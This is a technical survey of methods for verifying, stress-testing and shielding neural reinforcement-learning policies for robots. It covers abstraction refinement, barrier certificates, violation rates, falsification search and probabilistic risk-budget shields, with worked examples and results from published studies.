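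This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends it to worlds where an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The method has no time limit, unlike Bacci and Parker's, but it requires a policy that always picks the same action in the same state.

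When safety means keeping the probability of a crash below a limit, a single path to a crash may not be enough to show that the policy is unsafe. Suppose the limit is 10% and the solver finds two crash paths, each with a probability of 6%. Together they break the limit only if the robot can follow both from the same starting state. If one starts in cell 9 and the other in cell 8, the abstraction has wrongly added the risks of two different starting states, and the algorithm has to separate them. The algorithm repeats the check with different limits to narrow the upper and lower bounds on the true worst-case probability.

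Vinzent and colleagues tested this on planning puzzles, such as one in which blocks can fall onto a table that must not get too full. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. The algorithm finished within its limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory in 16 of 32 cases. It took 18 seconds to find that one policy for four blocks had a worst-case failure probability between 37% and 41%. For another policy, with 64 units per layer, it took about two hours and found a probability between 17% and 19%.

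That 19% is the lowest upper bound in the set, and in 10 of the 16 finished cases the policy's worst-case chance of failure was at least 95%. The experiments therefore show that the method can measure how unsafe a policy is, but they include no policy that it proved nearly safe. General-purpose model checkers did much worse. Of the five that the team tried, one finished a single case and the others finished none.

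The model has to list every possible outcome of every action, with its probability. If blocks fall twice as often as the model assumes, the true risk can exceed the proven upper bound. The method also requires whole-number states, so an engineer would have to round a robot's position and speed, and the proof would apply to the rounded version.

### Finding a certificate

A certificate is a function that turns a question about endless runs into a question about one step. A barrier function *B* gives every state a number, and it proves safety if it meets three conditions:

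- *B*(*x*) < 0 for every state in which a run can start;
- *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every unsafe state;
- if *B*(*x*) < 0, then *B*(*f*(*x*, π(*x*))) < 0, so no step leads from a negative value to zero or above.

A run that meets these conditions starts below zero and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the cart at the start of this section, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. With speed *v* in metres per second and braking at 1 m/s²,

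$$B(d, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - d.$$

While the cart brakes, both distances shrink by the same amount, so *B* doesn't change. If it drives on at 1 m/s for a tenth of a second, *B* rises by 0.1. At that speed, the cart must therefore start braking as soon as the wall is within 60 cm. The policy that waits until 30 cm fails the third condition, because *B* rises from −0.05 at 55 cm to +0.05 one step later, at 45 cm.

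A Lyapunov function *V* proves that the robot eventually reaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The distance to the goal works if every step brings the robot closer, but a robot that has to move away from the goal to get round a shelf needs a different function.

Such functions are hard to find by hand for complicated robots, so researchers train neural networks to act as certificates. They sample states from many runs and penalise the network wherever it breaks a condition. Manganaris and colleagues explain that the trained network may still be an invalid certificate, either because no network of the chosen size can meet the conditions or because it breaks them between the sampled states. For example, a network trained on runs at up to 1 m/s might estimate the cart's stopping distance well at those speeds but underestimate it at 2 m/s,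 where the cart needs 2 m to stop.

Someone therefore has to verify the certificate too. A solver searches for a state that breaks any of the conditions, the developer adds that state to the training data, and the two steps repeat until the solver proves that no such state remains. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification but don't remove it. A failed certificate doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because a different certificate might work.

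Manganaris and colleagues see an advantage in being able to fit a certificate to recorded runs without an explicit model. But the third condition is about the next state, so proving that it holds everywhere still requires limits on what *f* can do. If a wet floor reduces the cart's braking to 0.8 m/s², the cart needs 62.5 cm to stop from 1 m/s. It would hit the wall even if it began to brake 60 cm away, as the certificate requires.

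### Training a policy that is easier to check

All these methods try to prove something about a finished policy. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues instead make verification part of training. They divide the state space into boxes and show the network only the edges of the box that the robot is in, so the network chooses the same action for every state in a box.

This makes the proof much simpler, because a model checker needs only one action per box, not how the network computed it. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car that has to drive up a hill. One box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. If the network accelerates to the right, the car ends up at a position between 0.11 and 0.39 with a speed between 0.015 and 0.025. That range overlaps four boxes, which the model checker records as the possible next boxes.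 Once it has done this for every box the car can reach, it has a finite map on which it can check safety and whether the car always gets to the top.

If the check fails, Trainify splits the boxes where the property fails and trains the network further. It does not test whether a counterexample is real, so some rounds of training are unnecessary.

Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property that the team tried, on six standard control tasks. For conventionally trained networks, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 verified eight. This comparison overstates Trainify's advantage, because Verisig did not support the property in six of the other eight cases and was inconclusive in only two. However, simulations found violations in three of the conventionally trained cases and in none of Trainify's.

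For the hill task with 200 units per layer, Trainify took 29 seconds per round to check that the car reaches the top, while Verisig took about an hour. On one small network Verisig was faster, taking 5 seconds to Trainify's 89. Trainify's running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, which grows quickly with the number of inputs. The hill task has only two inputs, but the TurtleBot has nine, and dividing each into ten intervals would produce a billion boxes.

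### Leaving room for errors in the model

Trainify also assumes that the developer knows exactly how the system moves. *Learning on Abstract Domains* shows how to relax this assumption by widening every computed range by a margin ε before looking up the next boxes. The guarantee then holds as long as the model's error stays within ε at each step.

With an exact model, the robot that halves its distance to the wall at each step never touches the wall. If its wheels can slip by up to 5 cm per step, its distance after three steps is between 3.75 and 23.75 cm, and it may hit the wall on the fourth. If it instead halves its distance to a point 20 cm from the wall, it always stays at least 10 cm from the wall, even with the slip.

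The model must also include what the robot senses. Bacci and Parker assume that the policy receives the full state, but the TurtleBot measures only seven distances. To predict its next readings, the model would have to represent the room and everything in it, and near people it would also have to cover everywhere a person could move.

Marzari and colleagues list as an open question how to give guarantees for a range of possible environments with a manageable amount of computation. Even with a good method, someone has to supply the margin. The 5 cm of slip has to come from measurements on real floors, which have the same limits as any record of tests without failures.

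## How can the conditions under which a robot fails be found?

A single counterexample may be a rare case, or it may belong to a large set of similar situations that the robot encounters every day. An engineer who wants to retrain the policy or restrict where the robot works needs to know how large that set is and which situations it includes.

### Measuring the unsafe share of a region

The violation rate is the share of an input region in which the policy picks a forbidden action. If *P* describes the region and *Q* the forbidden outputs of the network *N*, then

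$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x : P(x) \land Q(N(x))\}}{\mathrm{vol}\{x : P(x)\}},$$

where "vol" is the area or volume of a set.

The toy policy with two ReLUs is small enough to work this out by hand. Put the goal as far away as possible (*G* = 1), and require a left turn whenever the front distance *F* is between 0 and 0.3 and the left distance *L* is between 0.1 and 0.5. The scores are then

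$$\text{forward} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 0.2) + 0.1, \qquad \text{left} = L - 0.1.$$

Over the whole rectangle, the score for forward ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and the score for left from 0 to 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which action scores higher. The next step is to cut the rectangle into 12 squares with sides of 0.1 and bound the scores in each. Ignoring exact ties, which take up no area, forward scores higher throughout three squares, left scores higher throughout seven, and two are undecided. Cutting the two undecided squares into quarters gives eight smaller ones, of which two are unsafe, two are safe and four are still undecided.

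| Stage | Proved unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided | Violation rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 12 squares | 25% | 58.3% | 16.7% | 25% and 41.7% |
| Undecided squares cut into quarters | 29.2% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 29.2% and 37.5% |

The true rate is one third. The boxes also show that the robot wrongly keeps driving wherever *L* is below 0.2 and never does so where *L* is above 0.4.

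The rate depends only on the region the engineer wrote down, not on where the robot works. This policy never makes the mistake in a building where the left clearance *L* is always above 0.4, but makes it every time in a passage where *L* stays between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Listing the unsafe regions

Some methods return a list of the unsafe boxes. Marzari and colleagues explain that an exact list is harder to compute than a yes-or-no answer because the problem is #P-hard, like counting all the solutions to a puzzle. Exact methods also tend to break the unsafe set into so many fragments that they run out of memory and nobody can read the result.

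Approximate methods miss some of the unsafe set but run faster. On a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, covered 90.8% of the unsafe set in 12.8 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On a harder task, where one aircraft must join another in formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% in 66 seconds, while PREMAP covered 79% in 656 seconds.

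The rule for clean test records can be used to check a box by sampling. If 300 random points in the box all trigger the unsafe action, then with 95% confidence at most about 1% of the box is safe. The points have to be new, since a box drawn around known failures is certain to contain them.

An incomplete list is good enough for choosing training data, but inputs outside the boxes may still be unsafe. On a simulated spacecraft landing, the approximate methods that Marzari and colleagues compare missed about a quarter of the unsafe set. Finding where the robot may safely go requires an outer bound, which contains every unsafe input and probably some safe ones.

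When only the number of violations matters, Counting-ProVe can estimate it without listing them all. It halves the region repeatedly, counts the violations in one of the final pieces and doubles that count once for each halving, so ten halvings multiply it by 1,024. The estimate has a probabilistic guarantee even though violations rarely divide evenly between the halves. The method works poorly when the violation rate is below about 1%.

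### Two surgical robots in simulation

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi et al., 2021) applied the violation rate to a simulated surgical arm. In kidney tumour surgery, the arm has to grasp the fat covering the kidney and lift it to expose the tumour. The researchers defined a safe workspace away from the ribs and spine and trained two policies with PPO, one of which was penalised whenever the arm left the workspace or touched an organ.

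Each of eleven properties covered one limit of the workspace in one phase of the task. The average violation rate was 3.07% for the policy with the penalty and 27.02% for the one without, and both exposed the tumour about equally well. But the penalised policy's low average obscures a rate of 24.4% on the limit that protects the spine. Few surgeons would accept that rate, even though the policy had a rate of zero on nine other properties.

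Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This is true only if the arm spends no more time in the unsafe part of the region than that part's share of the volume would suggest. They compared the unsafe states with those the arm visited in 1,000 simulated runs, and found that it rarely entered the unsafe ones. However, they plotted only two of the eight inputs, so the comparison is only rough support for the bound.

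The team also tried penalising violations of only some of the limits. One policy, trained on approach-phase limits in two of the three directions, never broke those limits anywhere in the region, but it broke one limit in the third direction everywhere.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used proofs to choose between policies that steer an endoscope through a simulated colon. They reduced the camera image to a 4-by-4 grid of brightness values. The colon wall reflects the endoscope's light, so a bright edge means the wall is close. Four properties forbade steering towards an edge when its squares had a brightness of at least 0.8 and the rest of the image was at 0.6 or below.

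The team verified 300 policies trained with ordinary PPO and 300 trained with L-PPO, a version that also trains the policy to keep the expected time in contact with the wall below a limit.

| Forbidden action | PPO policies with a violation (of 300) | L-PPO policies with a violation (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering up towards the wall | 300 | 221 |
| Steering down towards the wall | 246 | 198 |
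| Steering left towards the wall | 80 | 53 |
| Steering right towards the wall | 167 | 161 |
| *Policies that passed all four checks* | *0* | *3* |

These are counts of policies, not violation rates, so a policy that violates a property on a tiny fraction of inputs counts the same as one that violates it on half of them. Corsi and colleagues call the three policies that passed "completely safe", but none of the four properties covers an image with a square at 0.7.

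### Do small unsafe regions matter?

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an unsafe region can be ignored when it covers only a tenth of a percent of a policy's inputs and the policy has never crashed in testing. They started runs close to the unsafe inputs that a verifier had found. They also computed the violation rate, which they call the "adversarial rate", separately for each part of the input space to map where a policy is weak.

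They began with a simple grid world in which an agent has to avoid obstacles. They tested 25 policies for about 120,000 steps each, and none collided with anything. The verifier still found unsafe inputs for every policy, covering between 0.05% and 0.09% of the input space. Between 1.1% and 2.1% of runs that started near those inputs ended in a collision.

The effect was much larger for a simulated TurtleBot 4 with 15 lidar readings. Five policies trained with PPO collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary runs and in 17% to 23% of runs that started near their own unsafe inputs.

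Those starting points were weak spots of the individual network rather than places that are difficult for any robot. When the team placed the other four policies near the unsafe inputs of the fifth, they collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual. All five policies had the same training apart from the random seed, so an engineer can't assume that one policy will fail in the same places as another, even if they were trained the same way.

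### Turning recorded runs into a graph

A box in a space of 17 sensor readings is precise, but an engineer can't learn much from it about how the robot comes to fail. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, instead describe failures as paths through a readable graph, which they build with an existing method called Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization (CAPS).

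CAPS uses a decision tree to group similar states from recorded runs of the policy. Each group becomes a node, labelled with phrases the user defined in advance, such as "near the start" or "left of the risk area". An arrow shows where the policy's action leads, and its probability is based on how often the recorded runs went that way.

Le and colleagues add a risk estimate to each node. A neural network, the risk critic, learns to predict the total safety cost that will follow an action:

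$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\; c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where *c* is the cost of an unsafe event and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ discounts later ones. Nodes with an estimate above a threshold count as unsafe. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the chance of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe node, and compares it with the required minimum *p*:

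$$\Pr(\neg\,\textit{unsafe}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{goal}) \ge p.$$

**U** is the "until" operator.

In an invented example, a robot makes 100 recorded runs. In 90 it crosses open floor to the goal. In the other 10 it passes beside a wall, and three of those 10 runs enter an unsafe node. Storm computes the probability of avoiding that node as 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97%, which satisfies a requirement of 95%. If six of the 10 runs had entered the node, the result would be 94%, and Storm would return the path from the start, past the wall, to the unsafe node. In one navigation task that Le and colleagues studied, Storm returned a path that ran north-east from the start to a node near the risk area, then east into that area.

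Le and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they say that a violation found this way proves with certainty that the policy is unsafe. A path through the graph can join the start of one run to the end of another even when no single run could follow the whole path, as in the spurious crash in the ten-cell corridor. The graph's actions can also differ from the policy's. They agreed in over 83% of nodes in one navigation task, but in only 51% in a maze and 37% in an insulin-dosing task. An engineer should replay the path in the simulator before trusting it.

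### Searching where the recordings are thin

If Storm finds no violation, the policy may be safe, or the recordings may have missed the failures. Le and colleagues therefore follow the check with a search that runs the policy in a simulator:

1. Rank the recorded states by estimated risk and start from the riskiest.
2. Measure how well the recordings cover the current state and action. Five networks, trained on the same data, each turn the pair into a list of numbers. Where the data are plentiful, the networks should roughly agree, so a large disagreement indicates a poorly covered state.
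3. If the networks agree, change the state slightly to move it towards less familiar territory, and repeat up to a set number of times.
4. Record a violation if the risk critic's estimate exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, let the policy take one step and return to step 2.

The change in step 3 follows a gradient:

$$s' = s + \alpha\,\nabla_s \left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{\text{next}}, a') - Q(s,a) \right|^2.$$

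Here *Q* is a learned estimate of future reward. The expression between the bars compares this estimate with what is learned from one further step. A large gap suggests that the estimate is poor in that part of the state space, and the search moves in the direction that widens the gap.

Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose the policy must keep between 65 and 105 mg/dL. Storm found between 5 and 11 violating paths per task. With a limit of 100 runs, the search recorded 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two other methods. One of these searches only for poorly covered states, and the other, DRLFuzz, searches only for risky ones.

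On the insulin task, DRLFuzz found the most violations (100), but they lay close to the recorded data, at an average distance of 5.8 (scaled by the spread of the data), compared with more than 49 for the combined search. The combined search's failures were also more varied on this task. In the two navigation tasks, DRLFuzz was faster and its failures were about twice as varied.

These counts don't measure how often the policy fails, because the search starts from the riskiest states on record and each run stops at its first violation. The search records a violation when the risk critic's estimate is high, so the robot might have recovered from some of the 94.

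### States that no run has visited

The building in the 100 recorded runs might have a side door that none of them used. The graph has no node for the door, so Storm treats the chance of going through it as zero. But 100 runs without an event are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. If the policy goes through the door in 3% of runs and always falls down the stairs behind it, the chance of reaching the goal safely is about 94% rather than 97%, and the policy fails the requirement it appeared to meet.

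When Le and colleagues added a component that replaces risky actions and repeated the tests on the two navigation tasks, Storm found no violations, but the search still recorded 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Storm's results also depended on how the states were grouped. With k-means, a standard clustering method, in place of CAPS, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other two tasks, although the policies were the same.

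The search improves on the graph because it can reach states that were not recorded. But it starts at a recorded state and moves away in small steps, so it explores states near the data and could easily miss a separate region such as the stairs. It also needs a simulator that can place the robot in any chosen state, and it can find a fall on the stairs only if the simulator includes them.

The algorithm also does not check whether the policy could reach an altered state in normal use. On the insulin task, allowing up to 20 changes per step raised the altered states' average distance from the data to 534. Some of those states may occur in rare patients, and others may be impossible in a living body.

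Le and colleagues offer a guarantee of the "probably approximately correct" kind: if an unsafe run exists, the chance that both Storm and the search miss it is at most δ. The proof needs three assumptions:

- every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node with a high risk estimate;
- the risk critic's error is at most $\varepsilon_r$ for every state and action;
- the five networks disagree about pairs outside the data, except with probability at most δ.

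The first assumption is hard to justify. As Le and colleagues point out, a graph made from recorded runs leaves out whatever the runs left out, so it can't be assumed to contain every danger. The limit on the critic's error is almost as hard to meet, because it has to hold even where the critic had no data to learn from. The theorem is useful for showing what would have to be true, but the experiments don't establish any of it, and δ should not be quoted as the chance of a missed failure. For now, the search is best regarded as a good way to find more failures.

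### Training on the failures

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) turn known failures into training exercises while the policy is still learning. The agent explores as usual, but exploration pauses if a statistical test shows that it is breaking the safety requirement too often. The program then draws boxes around the unsafe states seen so far and builds a small Markov decision process from the recorded runs. An optimiser extracts the smallest part of this model in which the chance of failure is above the limit.

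The agent uses that fragment as a small simulator, replaying recorded steps in it and receiving a penalty each time it reaches an unsafe state. The penalty lowers the value the agent assigns to the actions that led there, but no action is forbidden. The program produces on average between 6 and 21 different fragments per pause, and then exploration resumes.

Ji and Filieri compared this with Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for each action in each state, and with DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Their abstract reports that violations fell by 40.3% on average, but their results table shows that 40.3% is the average relative rise in the share of safe runs. Violations fell by about 29%.

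| Task | Safe runs, standard method | Safe runs, with counterexamples | Relative rise in safe runs | Relative fall in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 29.9% | 57.2% | 91% | 39% |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 31% | 16% |
| Hybrid grid | 54.8% | 68.7% | 25% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 14% | 29% |
| *Average* | | | *40.3%* | *29%* |

Reward stayed about the same or improved in three tasks and fell from 0.947 to 0.86 in the Mars rover task. Ji and Filieri describe the experiments as preliminary, and all four tasks involve moving a point around a map. Even with the method, between 22% and 56% of training runs included a violation, a rate that would be unacceptable for a physical robot near people. These violations occurred partly because the agent has to encounter a danger before it can practice avoiding it.

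More recent work generates new situations instead of replaying old ones. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy and then draw two boundaries around its safe behaviour, one strict and one generous. The safety of states between the boundaries is uncertain. They use a generative network to produce more of these states, then train the policy on them.

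The bounds on the probability of a violation narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged walker, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a pole-balancing task. Most of the gain is in certainty about that probability, and an upper bound of 18% is still far from safe. The generative network also learns from states that the policy has already reached, so it is more likely to produce variations on them than a new kind of danger.

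Retraining can also move a failure instead of removing it. Corsi and colleagues mapped the unsafe regions of a grid-world policy at intervals over its last 60 training updates, when its test performance had levelled off. The regions kept shifting, and places that had been safe at one check were unsafe at the next. Verification after any retraining therefore has to include the parts of the input region that passed before.

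## How can unsafe actions be blocked while a robot learns and works?

Engineers may never get a policy with no known flaws, but a shield lets them use a flawed one. The shield checks each action the policy proposes and either passes it to the motors or replaces it with a safer one. This check doesn't depend on how the network chose the action, so a shield can be used even with a policy that has only just started to learn.

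The shield needs a model of how the world responds to the robot, but the model can leave out anything that does not affect safety. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) built a shield for a version of the video game Pac-Man from a model that included the player and a ghost but not the coins the player collects. Even this reduced model had more than 100,000 states.

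### Computing the risk of an action

The engineer first marks the unsafe states, such as those in which the robot touches an obstacle. A program then computes the minimal risk *V*(*s*) of every state: the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from *s* if the robot takes the safest available action at every step from then on. This is 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state

$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

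Value iteration solves these equations by starting with 0 for every state that isn't unsafe and repeatedly recalculating all the values. After *k* rounds, each value is the chance of an accident within *k* steps, so stopping early gives an answer that is too low. Suppose a robot is on a narrow ledge, where each step gives it a 1% chance of falling, a 9% chance of reaching the far end and a 90% chance of staying on the ledge. Its true risk is 10%, but value iteration gives 4.1% after five rounds and 6.5% after ten.

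A shield based on the lower figures would let through actions it should block. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which runs a second calculation that starts too high and comes down. After 50 rounds for the ledge, the two calculations give 9.9% and 10.5%, and the shield uses the higher value.

The risk of an action is the average minimal risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

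$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

For example, an action might take the robot onto a wet patch beside a staircase with probability 0.1, and onto safe open floor otherwise. If the wet patch has a minimal risk of 0.4, the action's risk is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If the patch's minimal risk is 0.6, the action's risk is 0.06 and the shield blocks it.

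### Absolute and probabilistic shields

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced absolute shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. An absolute shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to has a minimal risk of zero. Each of those states also has at least one allowed action, so a robot that starts in a safe state can stay safe forever. The cart's barrier function gives such a shield, which lets the cart drive on only if its stopping distance will still be shorter than its distance to the wall one step later.

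Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that an absolute shield never interferes with a perfectly safe policy, but blocks any action that could lead to an accident, even if the chance is one in a billion. In one test, a policy trained only for reward crossed a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The absolute shield allowed just 2% of its actions.

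Nils Jansen and colleagues later proposed probabilistic shields, which accept some risk. Their shield compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed cutoff like 0.05. It allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le V(s),$$

where the engineer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest alternative. This always leaves the robot something to do, whereas a cutoff of 0.05 would block everything in a state where even the safest action has a risk of 0.06.

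But if the safest action has no risk, twice its risk is still zero, and the shield becomes absolute. This happened in all of Heck and colleagues' test models, so they also tried a version that allows a fixed margin above the safest action's risk.

### Small risks add up

None of these per-step limits above zero puts a useful limit on the risk of a whole run. The calculation for the wet patch assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the action. In practice, if it reaches the open floor, the policy can take another 4% risk at the next opportunity, and the shield will allow that too. After twenty independent risks of this size, the chance of an accident is

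$$1 - 0.96^{20} \approx 56\%.$$

A lower threshold only delays the problem, since two hundred risks of 0.5% add up to 63%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by giving the robot a risk budget *q*, the largest chance of an accident that it may still run. When the policy chooses an action, it also chooses a budget *q*(*s′*) for each state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

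$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge V(s').$$

The first stops the policy from allocating more risk than its budget allows. The second ensures that each state's budget covers the risk that the robot can't avoid there.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 5% and takes the action that might lead to the wet patch. The wet patch needs a budget of at least 40%, and the robot reaches it with probability 0.1, so it uses up 0.1 × 40% = 4%. The remaining 1% is for the open floor, which the robot reaches with probability 0.9, so the budget there is at most 1% ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1%. If the robot reaches the open floor and the policy proposes another action with a 4% risk, the shield blocks it. The total risk stays within the original 5% however long the robot runs.

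The team trained PPO policies behind this shield in grid worlds, a data-streaming task and Pac-Man, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The policies stayed within their limits throughout training. In one grid world, the agent must get past a lake of lava, and 4% of its moves go in a random direction. Ordinary PPO learned almost immediately to take a short route that was too dangerous. With a limit of 1%, the shielded policy took much longer to find the safe route but ended up with nearly the full reward.

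### Why a shield sometimes has to block a safe policy

A risk budget works only with a policy that can divide it up, not with a finished policy that only outputs actions. Heck and colleagues prove that, for finished policies of this kind, any shield that enforces a limit on total risk must also interfere with at least one safe policy.

For example, a robot might enter the left or the right corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut with a 10% risk of an accident, and the limit for the whole run is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors has a total risk of 5% and is safe, but a policy that takes it in whichever corridor the robot enters has a risk of 10%. When the robot is in the left corridor and the policy proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right corridor. A shield that allows both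 shortcuts therefore lets the unsafe policy through, while one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a safe policy.

(The risk budget avoids this problem because the policy has to assign a budget to each corridor before the robot enters one. It can give 10% to the left and nothing to the right, or the reverse, but 10% for both would exceed the limit.)

Heck and colleagues instead build a shield that permits as much as it can without breaking the limit. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each run, the program reviews the blocked actions and permits each one if every policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the corridor example, the shield permits whichever shortcut the policy proposes first and keeps blocking the other. The program has to wait until the end of a run because a shield that permitted actions immediately could allow the left shortcut in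 one run and the right shortcut in another, bringing the total risk to 10%.

The shields were tested on a simulated delivery drone, with a 20% limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state. The drone's policy was trained only to maximize reward.

| Shield | Chance of reaching an unsafe state | Share of the policy's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
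| Fixed margin at each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built up during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built in advance from recorded runs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The fixed margin had no effect here, but it did well on a larger drone task. There it kept the risk to 13.9% and allowed 91.5% of the actions, while the two shields with a guarantee allowed about 74%. An engineer can't tell beforehand which outcome to expect.

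A limit of 20% is also very lenient for a real robot. With a limit of 5% on the smaller task, the guaranteed shields allowed only about a quarter of the actions, not much more than the absolute shield, so most of the benefit of accepting risk disappeared.

### Shields built from measured probabilities

The shields described so far require exact transition probabilities. Engineers usually have to estimate these from data, and errors in the estimates carry over to the shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and bases the shield on the worst values in those intervals.

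Suppose the robot has tried the action near the staircase 100 times and ended up on the wet patch ten times. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of ending up there runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. The action's worst-case risk is 0.176 × 0.4, or about 7%, so a robust shield with a threshold of 5% blocks it. After 1,000 tries and 100 visits to the wet patch, the interval is 8.2% to 12.0%, the worst-case risk is 4.8%, and the shield allows the action. A shield that used the 10% estimate alone would have allowed the action after the first 100 tries, a mistake if the true probability were 15%.

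In a full model, all the intervals have to be right at the same time. One safe way to have 95% confidence in 1,000 probabilities together is to give each interval a confidence of 99.995%, which makes the intervals wider, so more data is needed to narrow them.

Samples also can't rule out an event that hasn't happened yet, such as the robot going through the side door. The guarantee therefore depends on the engineer correctly listing the possible transitions, or correctly assuming that each one has at least a certain probability, so that enough samples would reveal it.

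The team tested the method on variants of the streaming, grid-world and Pac-Man tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from simple estimates often broke the safety limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and their rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge as the data grew. But in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

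Thousands of samples per action are easy to collect in a simulator. On a physical robot, someone would have to collect them before the shield existed, and some of the actions would be dangerous. The empirical check was small, with 15 episodes per measurement and three training seeds. Fifteen episodes without a failure would alone leave a 95% upper bound of 18% on the failure rate, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

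### Shields for continuous motion

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program can't compute the risk of each combination separately. Greg Anderson, Abhinav Verma, Işıl Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri addressed this in 2020 with REVEL, which pairs a neural network with a simple symbolic policy that a verifier can check quickly. The network controls the robot as long as the move it proposes would keep the robot in a region where the symbolic policy is proven safe. Otherwise the symbolic policy takes over.

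As training improves the combined policy, REVEL fits a new symbolic policy to imitate it and verifies the symbolic policy. The fallback improves along with the network, and nobody has to verify the network. But REVEL still relies on a worst-case model of the environment supplied in advance.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the model improve while the robot works. An expert proves a rule safe once, with symbols in place of the unknown quantities. For the cart, the rule might allow it to drive on only if the wall is further away than

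$$\text{distance covered before the next decision} + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where *v* is its speed at that decision and *b* is a braking rate that the cart can certainly achieve. If the engineer knows only that the cart brakes by at least 0.5 m/s per second, it needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s. Once measurements show that it brakes by at least 0.8 m/s per second, it needs only 62.5 cm. The shield can then let it go closer to the wall without a new proof.

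Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The shield has a budget for the total chance of error and stops updating its bounds when the budget runs out. The policy can learn when to use this budget. In the experiments, the budget was one in a thousand for a whole training run in one task and one in ten million per episode in the others.

| Simulated task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with a fixed shield | Return with an adaptive shield |
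|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over a hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any of these tasks, but a cautious shield can make learning impossible. In the river task, the robot has to cross a bridge whose location it doesn't know, and it can detect the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. The fixed shield cannot use what the robot observes, so the robot never learned to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

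Building such a shield takes skilled work. The four case studies required 32 proofs, of which a proof assistant completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues say that an experienced user could finish each of the other five in under an hour. That seems manageable for a train or an aircraft, whose motion engineers can describe with a few equations, but building a shield would be much harder for a robot hand that has to grasp soft objects.

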